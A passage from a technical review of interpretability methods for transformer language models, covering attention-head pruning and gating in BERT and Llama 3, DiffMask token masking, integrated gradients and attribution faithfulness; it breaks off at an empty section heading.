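Prasanna and colleagues stress that the random and unlikely parts did nearly as well as the super-survivors on six of the nine tasks. But on three of these six, no subnetwork beat guessing by more than three points, so the similar scores show only that all of them failed. Of the six tasks that the subnetworks could learn, the choice of parts made little difference on three and a large difference on the other three.

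The amount of training data may explain some of this. MNLI and the Quora task each have about 400,000 training examples, enough to teach a task to almost any part of BERT. The grammaticality and similarity tasks have 10,000 or fewer, so a subnetwork has to rely more on what it already contains. Retraining the same subnetworks on 10,000 MNLI examples would test this explanation. If this explanation is right, training on the large datasets obscures real differences between heads.

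### Winning tickets among weights and heads

Prasanna and colleagues tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. These subnetworks are called "winning tickets", and the large network is useful partly because it contains so many tickets.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on individual weights. They fine-tuned BERT, removed the 10% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their pretrained values, and repeated the cycle. They called a subnetwork a winning ticket if it trained to about the same score as the full model. They found winning tickets for every task, with 40% to 90% of the weights removed.

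The choice of ticket mattered a great deal for weights. With 70% of the weights removed, the winning ticket for MNLI reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the full model and 67.5% for a random selection of equal size. Prasanna and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own weight-pruning experiments. On sentence similarity, a random set of weights reached only 0.24 after retraining, compared with 0.79 for a random set of whole heads and blocks.

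A likely reason is that removing random weights damages every head, whereas removing random heads leaves the others intact. If many heads can do similar work, most random selections will include enough of them. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that BERT has no "losing" tickets when pruning removes whole heads and blocks.

They also describe the subnetworks of weights as much more stable across seeds, with standard deviations of around 0.01. But these measure variation in the share of weights that survive within each head or block, which can stay the same even if different weights survive each time.

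Chen and colleagues also tried each ticket on other tasks, and most did not transfer well. The exception was a ticket found with BERT's pretraining task, predicting masked words. This ticket worked across tasks with 70% of the weights removed, which suggests that the weights it kept are useful for language in general, while the other tickets depend on the task used to find them.

### What the surviving heads attend to

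If the surviving heads encoded special linguistic knowledge, it might be visible in their attention patterns. Prasanna and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights into five types. Diagonal patterns show attention to the previous or next word, and vertical ones show attention to punctuation and special markers such as SEP. Block patterns show attention spread evenly over a sentence, and a fourth type combines vertical and diagonal lines. Everything else is heterogeneous, the only type they thought could reflect a more complex linguistic relation.

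Super-survivors were no more likely than other heads to have heterogeneous patterns. The correlation was 0.015 for raw attention weights and 0.025 after adjusting for the length of the vectors that each head combines. These figures rule out a strong general tendency for heads with heterogeneous patterns to survive, but they leave room for a few real specialists, because a heterogeneous pattern does not prove that a head tracks grammar.

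This seems to contradict the translation study, where heads with clear functions survived longest. The two studies use different architectures and pruning methods, but they also define a meaningful head differently. The translation study counts a head that always attends to the neighbouring word as specialised, while Prasanna and colleagues put it in the diagonal category, which they consider trivial. Many of BERT's super-survivors had diagonal patterns, so on this point the studies' findings are closer than their conclusions.

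### Fitting every gate twice

Neither Michel and colleagues' score nor a single set of trained gates is enough to tell whether a head helps, harms or does nothing. A trained gate can stay near 1 because the head helps, or because the head has no effect and the loss therefore has no gradient to move the gate.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, resolve this ambiguity by fitting the gates twice on a frozen model. Each gate G multiplies the output of one head and is the sigmoid of a trainable number a. Training minimises

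Loss = −log P(correct text) − λ · (sum of all a, each clipped to a fixed range)

A positive λ pushes the gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. The fit has three stages:

1. With λ = 0, train the gates on the task alone.
2. From the resulting values, continue with a positive λ. Call the final gates G⁺.
3. Go back to the values from the first stage and continue with a negative λ. Call the final gates G⁻.

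Nam and colleagues describe three roles for attention heads and give each role a score. A facilitating head is helpful, and its gate tends to stay open when pushed to close. An interfering head is harmful, and its gate tends to stay closed when pushed to open. An irrelevant head makes no difference, and its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed.

| Role | Example of G⁺ | Example of G⁻ | Formula for the score | Score |
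|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.97 | 0.94 | G⁻ | 0.94 |
| Interfering | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 − G⁺ | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.03 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | 0.95 |

In the last row, the gate ends at 0.98 when λ pushes it open and at 0.03 when λ pushes it closed. The head's irrelevance score is 0.98 × (1 − 0.03), or about 0.95. Someone who fitted only G⁺ would see 0.98 and might mistake the head for one of the most important in the model.

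Nam and colleagues' table of roles gives this formula, but their running text gives G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would score the same head at only 0.0006. That expression does have a meaning. The three scores in the table add up to

G⁻ + (1 − G⁺) + G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) = 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺)

so it measures by how much they exceed 1. It is large only if a gate closes when pushed open and opens when pushed closed, which makes the head look facilitating and interfering at once.

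The size of λ determines how much a head has to matter for its gate to stay open. A small change in a changes the gate by G × (1 − G) times as much, a factor of at most 0.25. In the third stage, an open gate will therefore close unless closing it raises the loss at a rate of at least four times the size of λ at some point along the way. An "irrelevant" head can still have some effect, but it matters less than this threshold.

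Closing a gate here replaces the head's output with zero, which is probably less of a problem in Llama than in GPT-2.

### Roles of the heads in Llama 3

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used tasks covering syntax, common sense and mathematics, and ran ten fits with different random seeds for each combination of model and task. The method adds one trainable number per head, so a fit takes only minutes. It needs no hand-written labels or matched pairs of prompts because it uses next-token prediction.

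In the table below, a head counts as facilitating or irrelevant if its score for that role is at least 0.5. The last two columns give the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

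Mathematics needed about twice as many heads as the other tasks. Nam and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, since the models have to write out solutions in several steps. The length of these solutions could also contribute. The formula sums the loss over all the tokens of the correct text, while the λ term does not grow with length. The gate on a head that slightly improves the prediction of every token might therefore stay open for a long solution but close for a short answer. Repeating the fits with the loss averaged per token would separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

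To check the scores, Nam and colleagues set the gates to G⁺ and then switched individual heads on and off, starting with those that scored highest for a role. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, switching off irrelevant ones changed almost nothing, and switching off interfering ones made it more probable. These results match the predictions, so the scores reflect causes and not just correlations. But the scores arose in the same G⁺ setting, so the check does not show that an interfering head would do harm in the unmodified model, where every gate is 1.

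Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with causal mediation analysis, an older method that needs a specific hypothesis. A researcher corrupts a prompt, for example by shuffling the answers in a list of worked examples, then restores the output of one head at a time to see which head brings back the right answer. The heads this method identified also had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. Since a head might facilitate in one fit and not in another, Nam and colleagues used the highest score over 10 or 20 fits for every head, so the comparison is fair.

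### Heads that matter in some fits only

The last two columns of the table differ widely. For syntax, about 70% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but hardly more than 1% were in all ten. Interference was even less consistent. In every model, more than half of the heads interfered with syntax in at least one fit, but at most 0.2% did so in all ten.

Redundancy can produce this pattern even if each fit is correct. When either of two heads is enough, as in the toy model of Conmy and colleagues, the push towards 0 leaves only one gate open. If which gate stays open is random in each fit, each head has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being facilitating in all ten fits and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being facilitating at least once.

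Whether a head interferes can vary for a similar reason. If one head adds something to a token's vector that another head removes, the pair does no harm while both are active, but the first head starts to interfere once the second head's gate closes. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's function depends on which other heads are active.

However, some heads are consistently more useful than others. If every head had an independent 25.6% chance of being facilitating in each fit for syntax, 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once in ten fits and practically none in all ten. The actual figures are about 70% and 1%. The departure from chance is much larger for mathematics, where independent draws would make only about 0.2% of heads facilitating in all ten fits, but the models had between 18% and 38%. These heads are the best candidates for parts that the task requires.

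Prasanna and colleagues removed BERT's heads step by step using gradients, while Nam and colleagues fitted all the gates in Llama 3 together. Both found that different sets of heads can support the same task, so the variation in which BERT heads survive pruning now looks less like a peculiarity of one method. The Llama result is the stronger evidence because all ten fits used the same frozen model, so differences between fine-tuned models can't explain why the fits disagree. A single list of important heads is therefore one of several solutions, and a researcher needs repeated fits to find out which heads recur.

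### Instruction following and learning from examples

A facilitating head may contribute to any part of a task. To answer "cold" after seeing ten pairs of opposites and the word "hot", a model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites and also know the opposite of "hot". Inferring a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. As an alternative, Nam and colleagues tested prompts that describe the task in words and add only one example.

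To separate the two abilities, Nam and colleagues trained a single set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on the other:

Loss = Loss(prompts to retain) − Loss(prompts to forget)

The experiment used six simple tasks, such as giving opposites, capitalising words and translating from English into French. The gates were trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth. Gates that only suppressed knowledge about particular words would be unlikely to affect the sixth task in the same way as the other five.

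In the instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out task collapsed for the forgotten kind of prompt but often stayed high for the retained kind. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates that retained in-context learning lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0. Gates that retained instruction following cut in-context learning to 0, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Across the six tasks, performance on the retained prompts held up well in four when those prompts were lists of examples and in three when they were instructions.

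Some heads are thus necessary for one kind of prompt but not the other, at least in these tasks. Their function is less certain, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in length and layout. The gates might disable heads that process a long list of questions and answers, and leave inference itself unaffected. Testing the same gates on a list of examples in a different layout would help distinguish these possibilities.

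Both losses in the formula also contain the same λ term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. As printed, the formula therefore does nothing to close gates that neither kind of prompt needs. A closed gate could still be evidence that a head supports the forgotten ability, but an open one would again be ambiguous.

### Later uses of head gates

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) extends causal head gating to the feed-forward blocks of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. To find the parts that determine whether the model answers a question or declines, the paper replaces the next-token loss with one based on the margin between these two options. Fitting gates on heads and blocks together makes sense because, in the BERT experiments, removing blocks more than doubled the share of heads that had to remain.

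*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trains masks to select a fixed number of heads, between 2.8% and 4.2% of the total in three models, that influence whether a model reports the position of a change researchers injected into its computation. The study copies head outputs between runs with and without the injection, which avoids the problem of setting them to zero. It selects the heads that produce a report separately from those that suppress it, so it does not assume that the same heads do both.

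These gates and masks are the same for every input, whereas the language model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) computes each head's gate from the current token.

Which heads are dispensable depends on the loss. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) trains gates that are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass, but computes their gradients through a smooth sigmoid, as if the gates were soft. A penalty favours fewer open heads as long as the loss stays within a permitted increase. Removing the heads marked as redundant for the chosen task makes the model less able to repeat training text word for word, so those heads do contribute to memorisation.

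Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use causal head gating to make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. They fit gates separately for confident errors and confident correct answers, then permanently close a few heads, typically six to eight. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left an average gap of 4.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Rescaling the model's output probabilities, a standard remedy, left a gap of 5.7 points, but the difference between the two methods is no larger than the variation between runs.

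Their comparison of different masks is more informative about the gates. Nam and colleagues' categories imply that a model should do at least as well without its irrelevant and interfering heads. When Ren and colleagues closed all the heads that were not facilitating for confident correct answers, accuracy on MMLU fell from about 60% to 24%, roughly chance with four options. They had typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 examples, and heads that are not needed for a few dozen questions may be necessary for the rest of the test.

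Closing only the heads that they call interfering reduced accuracy to 43%. But their formula gives this label to heads whose gates stay open when pushed towards 1 and close when pushed towards 0, which are irrelevant heads in Nam and colleagues' scheme. The drop therefore shows that heads which look irrelevant on a small sample can matter a great deal on other questions, not that interfering heads help the model.

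## Differentiable masking of BERT's input tokens and hidden states

A mask over the tokens of a single text can explain why BERT gave a particular answer, which most gates on attention heads can't do because they have the same value for every input. A mask found by deleting words for as long as the prediction stays the same can leave out words that influenced the model. De Cao and colleagues designed DiffMask (differentiable masking) to avoid this error by predicting the mask from BERT's hidden states. DiffMask finds the right answer in a small artificial task and gives stable masks for BERT. How faithful those masks are on real text is less certain, because BERT was not trained on inputs masked this way and the networks that predict the masks can learn patterns that BERT doesn't use.

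### Erasure and hindsight bias

Erasure treats a token as irrelevant if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. An exact search for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the prediction is slow, because a text of 25 tokens has more than 33 million subsets. The usual shortcut removes one token at a time, which fails when words are redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either one may change nothing, so both seem irrelevant.

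Even a perfect erasure search has a flaw that De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. The search starts from the network's answer and looks for a short input that reproduces it, so it can delete inputs the network needed to reach that answer. In their example, a network reads up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and decides whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8, the answer is yes, and erasure can delete everything except a single 8 because one 8 is still more than zero 1s. But the network had to compare the two counts, since it is right on over 99% of test sequences, which would be impossible if it used only one digit.

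The same thing happens with SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of a Wikipedia passage. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentions San Jose State, the San Jose Marriott, Stanford University and the Santa Clara Marriott. Erasure keeps little but the answer, "Stanford University", and deletes even the question. BERT naturally picks those two words when it receives nothing else, but this doesn't show that it ignored the question when it had the whole text.

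### How DiffMask chooses tokens

DiffMask leaves the analysed model frozen and runs it twice:

1. Run the model on the full input, and store its output y and its hidden states.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth ℓ, let a small classifier read every token's input vector together with its hidden state. The classifier votes 1 to keep the token or 0 to drop it.
3. Multiply each token's votes, so that a single 0 is enough to drop it.
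4. Replace the input vector of every dropped token with a baseline vector b, which training learns and which is the same for all inputs.
5. Run the model on the masked input and compare the new output ŷ with y.

With v for the votes, z for the mask and x for the input vectors, steps 3 and 4 are

z_i = v_i⁽⁰⁾ · v_i⁽¹⁾ · … · v_i⁽ℓ⁾

x̂_i = z_i · x_i + (1 − z_i) · b

The votes are Hard Concrete gates, so they can be exactly 0 and gradient descent can still train the classifiers. Training needs no human labels. It minimises the number of tokens kept, on condition that the output hardly changes:

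minimise the sum over inputs of (number of tokens with z_i ≠ 0), subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m

D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of y · log(y/ŷ) over all possible answers, which is 0 if the two outputs are identical. The researcher chooses the margin m. Since gradient descent can't enforce such a condition directly, De Cao and colleagues use its Lagrangian form, with φ for the classifiers' parameters:

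max over λ ≥ 0, min over φ and b, of the sum over inputs of [number of tokens kept + λ · (D(y, ŷ) − m)]

If the outputs differ by more than m, the last bracket is positive and training raises λ, which increases the penalty on further differences. If they differ by less, λ falls and the classifiers can drop more tokens. The researcher therefore sets how much the output may change, instead of setting a fixed penalty per open gate as with the masks on BERT's weights.

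Using one set of classifiers for the whole dataset protects against hindsight bias. In the digit task, a classifier at the input level has access to a digit but not the query, so it has to keep everything. The next layer combines each digit with the query. Classifiers at this layer drop all digits except 8s and 1s, but keep every 8, because nothing in one digit's hidden state shows that another 8 would be enough.

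This protection weakens with depth. By BERT's upper layers, the hidden states may already contain the answer, and a classifier can use it to drop words that BERT needed earlier. De Cao and colleagues make this objection to a rival method that predicts masks from later layers, but it also applies to DiffMask's deepest masks. A mask from layer 20 shows which words are enough to reproduce the output after the first 20 layers have processed the input, but those layers may still have used the other words.

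Multiplying the votes also means that a token's chance of being kept cannot rise with depth. If every classifier keeps a token with probability 0.95, the token has a 28% chance of surviving all 25 levels of BERT-large, including the input. With probability 0.999 per level, the chance is 98%. A gradual loss of tokens from layer to layer may therefore come partly from the formula, unless the votes are very close to 0 or 1.

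### Masking hidden states instead of inputs

A variant of DiffMask applies the same formula to the hidden states at one layer and recomputes only the layers above it. Each layer has its own baseline and its own classifier, whose only input is the hidden state it may replace. This variant does not multiply votes, so a position can be dispensable at layer 5 but essential at layer 6.

Input masks show which words a prediction depends on, and hidden-state masks show where the necessary information is at a given depth. The two can differ greatly. For example, if attention has copied the meaning of "enjoyable" to the CLS position by layer 8, the prediction still depends on the word as an input but may no longer depend on the word's hidden state at that layer.

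### Checks with and without a known answer

In the digit task, the right attribution for hidden states is known. The network's first layer separates digits that occur in the query from those that do not, and a recurrent layer then counts them. The prediction should therefore depend equally on all the hidden states of the two queried digits and on nothing else. De Cao and colleagues compared several methods with this standard, including those of Guan and colleagues (2019) and Schulz and colleagues (2020), which add noise instead of erasing. The scores are average Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 for a perfect match.

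| Method | Divergence from the right answer |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

This is a clear success on an easy case. The network's hidden states have only two numbers each, and a straight line separates the relevant states from the rest. By contrast, hidden states in BERT-base have 768 numbers each and mix information from the whole sentence.

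In a second check, De Cao and colleagues tested how well gradient descent finds the smallest possible mask. They trained a small recurrent network to classify sentiment and searched exhaustively for the best masks on sentences of up to 25 words. They compared these with the masks found by gates fitted to each sentence separately and by REINFORCE, which tries random masks and makes the successful ones more likely. The gates found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE. On average, their masks also overlapped more with the optimal ones (F1 of 81% against 74%).

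The result supports the choice of gates over REINFORCE, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness. The test did not involve BERT, and its target was plain erasure, which has hindsight bias. It also left out the shared classifiers meant to prevent that bias.

De Cao and colleagues checked that masking did not harm the performance of BERT-base fine-tuned on film reviews. F1 was 37.9% on the full text, 38.3% with 46.3% of input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of hidden states masked. However, F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, not with BERT's original predictions. If masking corrected some predictions and spoiled about as many others, F1 would barely change, and a model with an F1 of 37.9% makes many errors that masking could correct. Counting the changed predictions would be a more direct test.

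The masks were also stable. Over five runs with different seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1. The masks varied far less than the head gates in Llama 3, perhaps because a shared classifier has to treat similar tokens alike across the dataset and can't choose arbitrarily among redundant ones in each text. But five classifiers trained on the same data could also agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

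Masks can easily go wrong without shared training. In an ablation, De Cao and colleagues fitted the gates and the baseline to one sentence at a time, and the method masked every hidden state at every layer while still preserving the output. It could do this because the baseline had adapted to that sentence and supplied whatever the layers above needed. A baseline shared by thousands of texts can't encode the output for each of them.

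### What the sentiment classifier keeps

In the film reviews, DiffMask dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation from the input and kept adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive or negative words through more layers than neutral ones. These patterns make the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model.

The markers CLS and SEP were not needed as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. Their input vectors are the same for every review, so replacing them with another constant removes no information specific to the text. Their hidden states do contain such information, because attention gathers it from the review. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT uses SEP to collect information about the sentence, which would explain why its hidden states matter so much even though the classifier does not read them.

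The last layer allows another check because the correct answer there is known. The output layer uses only the CLS vector, so no other hidden state at the last layer can affect the prediction. DiffMask gave the final CLS state the highest score in 99% of validation examples, compared with 71% for the method of Schulz and colleagues.

### How BERT narrows down an answer

The SQuAD experiments used BERT-large, which has 24 layers. DiffMask could drop conjunctions and prepositions from the lowest layers onwards, but it usually kept proper nouns and punctuation until after layer 14. Separators were important as inputs here, unlike in the film reviews. They mark where the question ends and the passage begins, while punctuation shows the boundaries of sentences that might contain the answer.

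DiffMask discarded "Santa Clara Marriott", a plausible but wrong answer to the question about the Broncos, only once it had the hidden states of layers 13 to 16. In the upper layers, it could mask more than 95% of all tokens and BERT still gave its original answer over 90% of the time. This is better evidence than the F1 scores for sentiment, because it compares BERT's answers with and without masking. Hidden-state masks also closed much more often from layers 13 to 14 onwards. These masks do not multiply votes across layers, so the formula can't have caused that increase.

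When BERT answered wrongly, DiffMask kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had not ruled out the correct answer. The objective encourages such masks because it preserves BERT's probabilities for all answers, not just the most probable one.

An earlier study, which looked at the hidden states directly, also found that BERT separates the answer from its rivals late. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, fine-tuned BERT on three question-answering datasets and projected the tokens of each example onto two dimensions, layer by layer. One question was "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and its answer was "detention". They describe four phases:

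1. In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic, with words about schools in one group and countries in another.
2. In the middle layers, "detention", "schools" and the names of countries that use this punishment move together.
3. Higher up, the question's tokens join those of the sentence that contains the answer.
4. In the last layers, "detention" separates from everything else.

Probes partly confirmed this order. They could detect entity types first, then relations between entities, and they distinguished relevant from irrelevant sentences best in the higher layers. Some errors were visible early. In one example, the question's tokens were grouped with the wrong sentence, and BERT then answered "lectures".

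The plots and probes show what the hidden states encode but not what BERT uses, so they complement DiffMask's results without confirming them. The fourth phase is also less informative than it looks, because the output layer scores each token from its last hidden state. Any model that answers confidently therefore has to make the answer's vector different from the others.

### Integrated gradients at every layer

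Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, traced the same process in BERT-base with integrated gradients. This method moves an input gradually from a baseline b to its real value x and averages the slope of the output along the way:

IG(x) = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x] dα

The averaging solves the problem of redundant words. Suppose a model's output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so removing one at a time gives both a score of 0. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises with both inputs until the halfway point and then stays level. The average slope for each input is therefore 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output.

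Ramnath and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline and 50 steps along the path. They treated each layer's incoming vectors as the input to the rest of the network, scored each passage word by the length of its resulting vector, and recorded the five highest-scoring words. The figures below are for SQuAD.

| Share of the top five words | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer | 27.0% | 30.8% | 34.6% |
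| Also in the question | 22.9% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| Within five words of the answer | 9.5% | 11.6% | 13.7% |

Ramnath and colleagues scored only the words in the passage, and found that those shared with the question lose importance in deeper layers, while the answer and the words around it gain importance. De Cao and colleagues found that BERT-large kept the question's tokens longer than the passage's. Both findings may hold, because BERT may still use "Broncos" in the question after it has stopped using the same word in the passage.

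Ramnath and colleagues' most surprising result concerns questions that ask "how many" or "how much". The five highest-scoring words included 5.6% of the passage's numbers at layer 0 and 17.7% at layer 10, although BERT answered 87% of these questions exactly right. They could not explain why the weight on confusable numbers rose despite such accurate answers.

The output layer may explain part of this. It gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so a higher score for "four" lowers the probability of "eight". Replacing the vector for "four" with zeros changes its score and therefore the probability of the right answer. A vector's length has no sign, so a competitor that lowers this probability can rank as high as a word that raises it. DiffMask may drop the same competitor because it only has to find a replacement that leaves the output nearly unchanged.

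The zero baseline is a weakness here too. De Cao and colleagues suspect that it is unsuitable for word vectors and is the main reason integrated gradients showed no clear pattern in their SQuAD example.

### Attribution from the lengths of vectors

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach, calculating each token's contribution from values BERT has already computed, without gates or a second run. It starts with the vector that token j contributes to token i through attention, which is the attention weight times j's transformed value, summed over heads. For i = j, it adds the vector that the residual connection carries past the attention block. It then applies the scaling of both layer normalisations and measures the length of the result. This gives one table of contributions per layer.

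They trace a prediction back to the input by multiplying the tables of successive layers, a technique called rollout. Suppose CLS takes 0.8 of its vector from itself and 0.2 from "hairy" in layer 2. In layer 1, CLS takes 0.1 from "hairy", and "hairy" takes 0.9 from itself. The input word "hairy" then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 to CLS after two layers.

On sentiment classification, the resulting ranking of tokens had an average correlation of 0.77 with a gradient-based ranking. For raw attention weights, the correlation was −0.11. Including vector lengths raised it to 0.44, and including the residual connection raised it to 0.73. Adding only the first of the two layer normalisations lowered it to −0.21, apparently because a few extreme weights in the two normalisations partly cancel when both are present.

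The correlation levelled off after the first few layers, and Modarressi and colleagues conclude that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early. They add that the decision can still change in later layers, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that BERT-large needed 13 to 16 layers to reject a wrong answer.

GlobEnc is fast, but it leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward blocks, which process every token at every layer. Its main test also compares it with another explanation method. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that such comparisons assume the other method is faithful. DiffMask at least runs the model again to see whether the selected tokens are enough.

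### Relevance computed by the classifiers

The second run can show that the remaining tokens are sufficient. De Cao and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the masks show what BERT "knows" at each layer about which tokens it can do without. That claim depends on the classifiers and is open to the same objection as claims based on any other probe.

For BERT-base, each classifier takes 1,536 numbers per token and has a hidden layer of 192 units, which gives it about 295,000 weights. A classifier could learn from the training data that "the" hardly ever affects sentiment and mask it at the input level, before BERT has computed anything. The mask would be correct, since removing "the" does leave the output unchanged, but it would be based on what the classifier had learned rather than on BERT's computation. One could test this by training the same classifiers on hidden states from a BERT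 with randomised layers, while still masking the original model. If these classifiers could still mask a token, then masking it would not require knowledge from BERT's trained layers.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a trained mask predictor can badly mislead. The paper examines L2X, a method that trains one network to select parts of an input and a second network to make a prediction from the selection. L2X reached 96% accuracy on images of handwritten digits when it kept only one pixel from each image. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it kept.

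The same design can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. If a blood test determines whether a doctor should rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray, the first network can read the blood test and select only the relevant image. The second network infers the test result from which image was selected, and the explanation leaves the blood test out.

DiffMask largely avoids both problems because the model that receives the masked input is frozen and can't learn a code. It would be much harder to make BERT predict "positive" by keeping a meaningless word, unless BERT already responded to that word that way. But Jethani and colleagues note that methods which keep the original model have to give it inputs unlike those it was trained on.

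Withholding the correct label from the mask predictor is not enough. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a method selects features without access to the label, the selected features can't on average predict the label better than the full input does. But the one-pixel selector had no access to the label either, only to the image. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) sets a stricter condition, under which learning that a particular selector chose these features must not change the probability of the label. The one-pixel selector fails this condition because its choice of pixel reveals the digit.

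A smaller mask predictor can learn less on its own. *Selective Explanations* (2024) uses a method for large language models in which a single linear map predicts each token's importance from the model's own vector for that token. For vectors of BERT-base's length, this map would have 769 parameters instead of 295,000. It could still learn that "the" is unimportant, but it would struggle to infer relevance from a complicated combination of features.

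### Inputs unlike those in training

A text in which half the tokens have the same learned vector is unlike anything BERT was trained on, so the model's output may reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the missing words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgement by replacing the word with the mask marker and comparing the two outputs. No fine-tuning example contained only the marker, so the output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, and therefore so does the explanation.

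Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the input of fine-tuned models in five ways. On sentiment classification, BERT's accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more when tokens were replaced with zero vectors than when they were replaced with the mask token. Training models on both the original texts and masked copies raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the five methods.

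This training also made the explanations look worse. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search over masks could find a few words that kept BERT's full confidence in its original prediction. In models trained on masked text, keeping only the best words from the same kind of search lowered confidence by 15 points. A few words may therefore seem sufficient for an ordinary BERT partly because unusual inputs can push its confidence to an extreme. The same could be true of DiffMask's SQuAD results with over 95% of tokens masked, though its learned baseline may disturb BERT less than a standard replacement.

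Hase and colleagues also fitted masks to individual texts by gradient descent, which often did worse than random search with the same computing budget. On SNLI, the gradient masks lost 17.6 points of confidence, while random search lost none. A trained network that predicted importance did so badly in early experiments that they left it out. They did not report results for DiffMask, and a low score on this measure would not be conclusive, because DiffMask deliberately gives up some very small masks to avoid hindsight bias.

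Madsen and colleagues confirmed the problem on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked texts than always guessing the most common label would. They solved this by masking a random share of the tokens in half the training examples, which did not lower accuracy on normal text in any of 16 datasets.

With such a model, they could test explanations by masking tokens in order of supposed importance and comparing the drop in performance with that from masking random tokens. On sentiment, removing one token at a time scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and the best variant of gradient times input 7.1, where higher is better. GlobEnc was evaluated against a method close to the last of these, so its high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The comparison covered nine methods but not DiffMask.

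This solution changes the model that needs explaining. It suits someone about to train a classifier, but it can't show whether masks were faithful to an existing BERT. Researchers also can't simply compare scores between the two kinds of model, because *Robust Infidelity* (2023) finds that measures based on repeated masking are generally unsuitable for comparing different models.

### The choice of margin

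The number of tokens DiffMask drops also depends on the margin m, the permitted change in output. De Cao and colleagues used 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for SQuAD. If BERT gives an answer a probability near 1, a divergence of m lets that probability fall to e^(−m).

| Margin | Lowest permitted probability for an answer BERT was certain of |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |

At a margin of 1, another answer could overtake the original one without breaking the condition, though the high share of unchanged SQuAD answers shows that this was uncommon. "Irrelevant" tokens are those BERT can lose while its output stays within the margin. A stricter margin would presumably keep more of them, and it could also change the layer at which "Santa Clara Marriott" disappears. The sentiment and SQuAD results are also harder to compare because the two experiments used different margins.

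The Lagrangian form has a single λ for all inputs, so it controls only the average divergence, and texts that stay well within the margin can make up for others that exceed it. Before trusting the mask for a particular text, a researcher should check how much the output changed for that text, and repeat the training with several margins to see which tokens the mask always keeps.

### Later tests on images and agents

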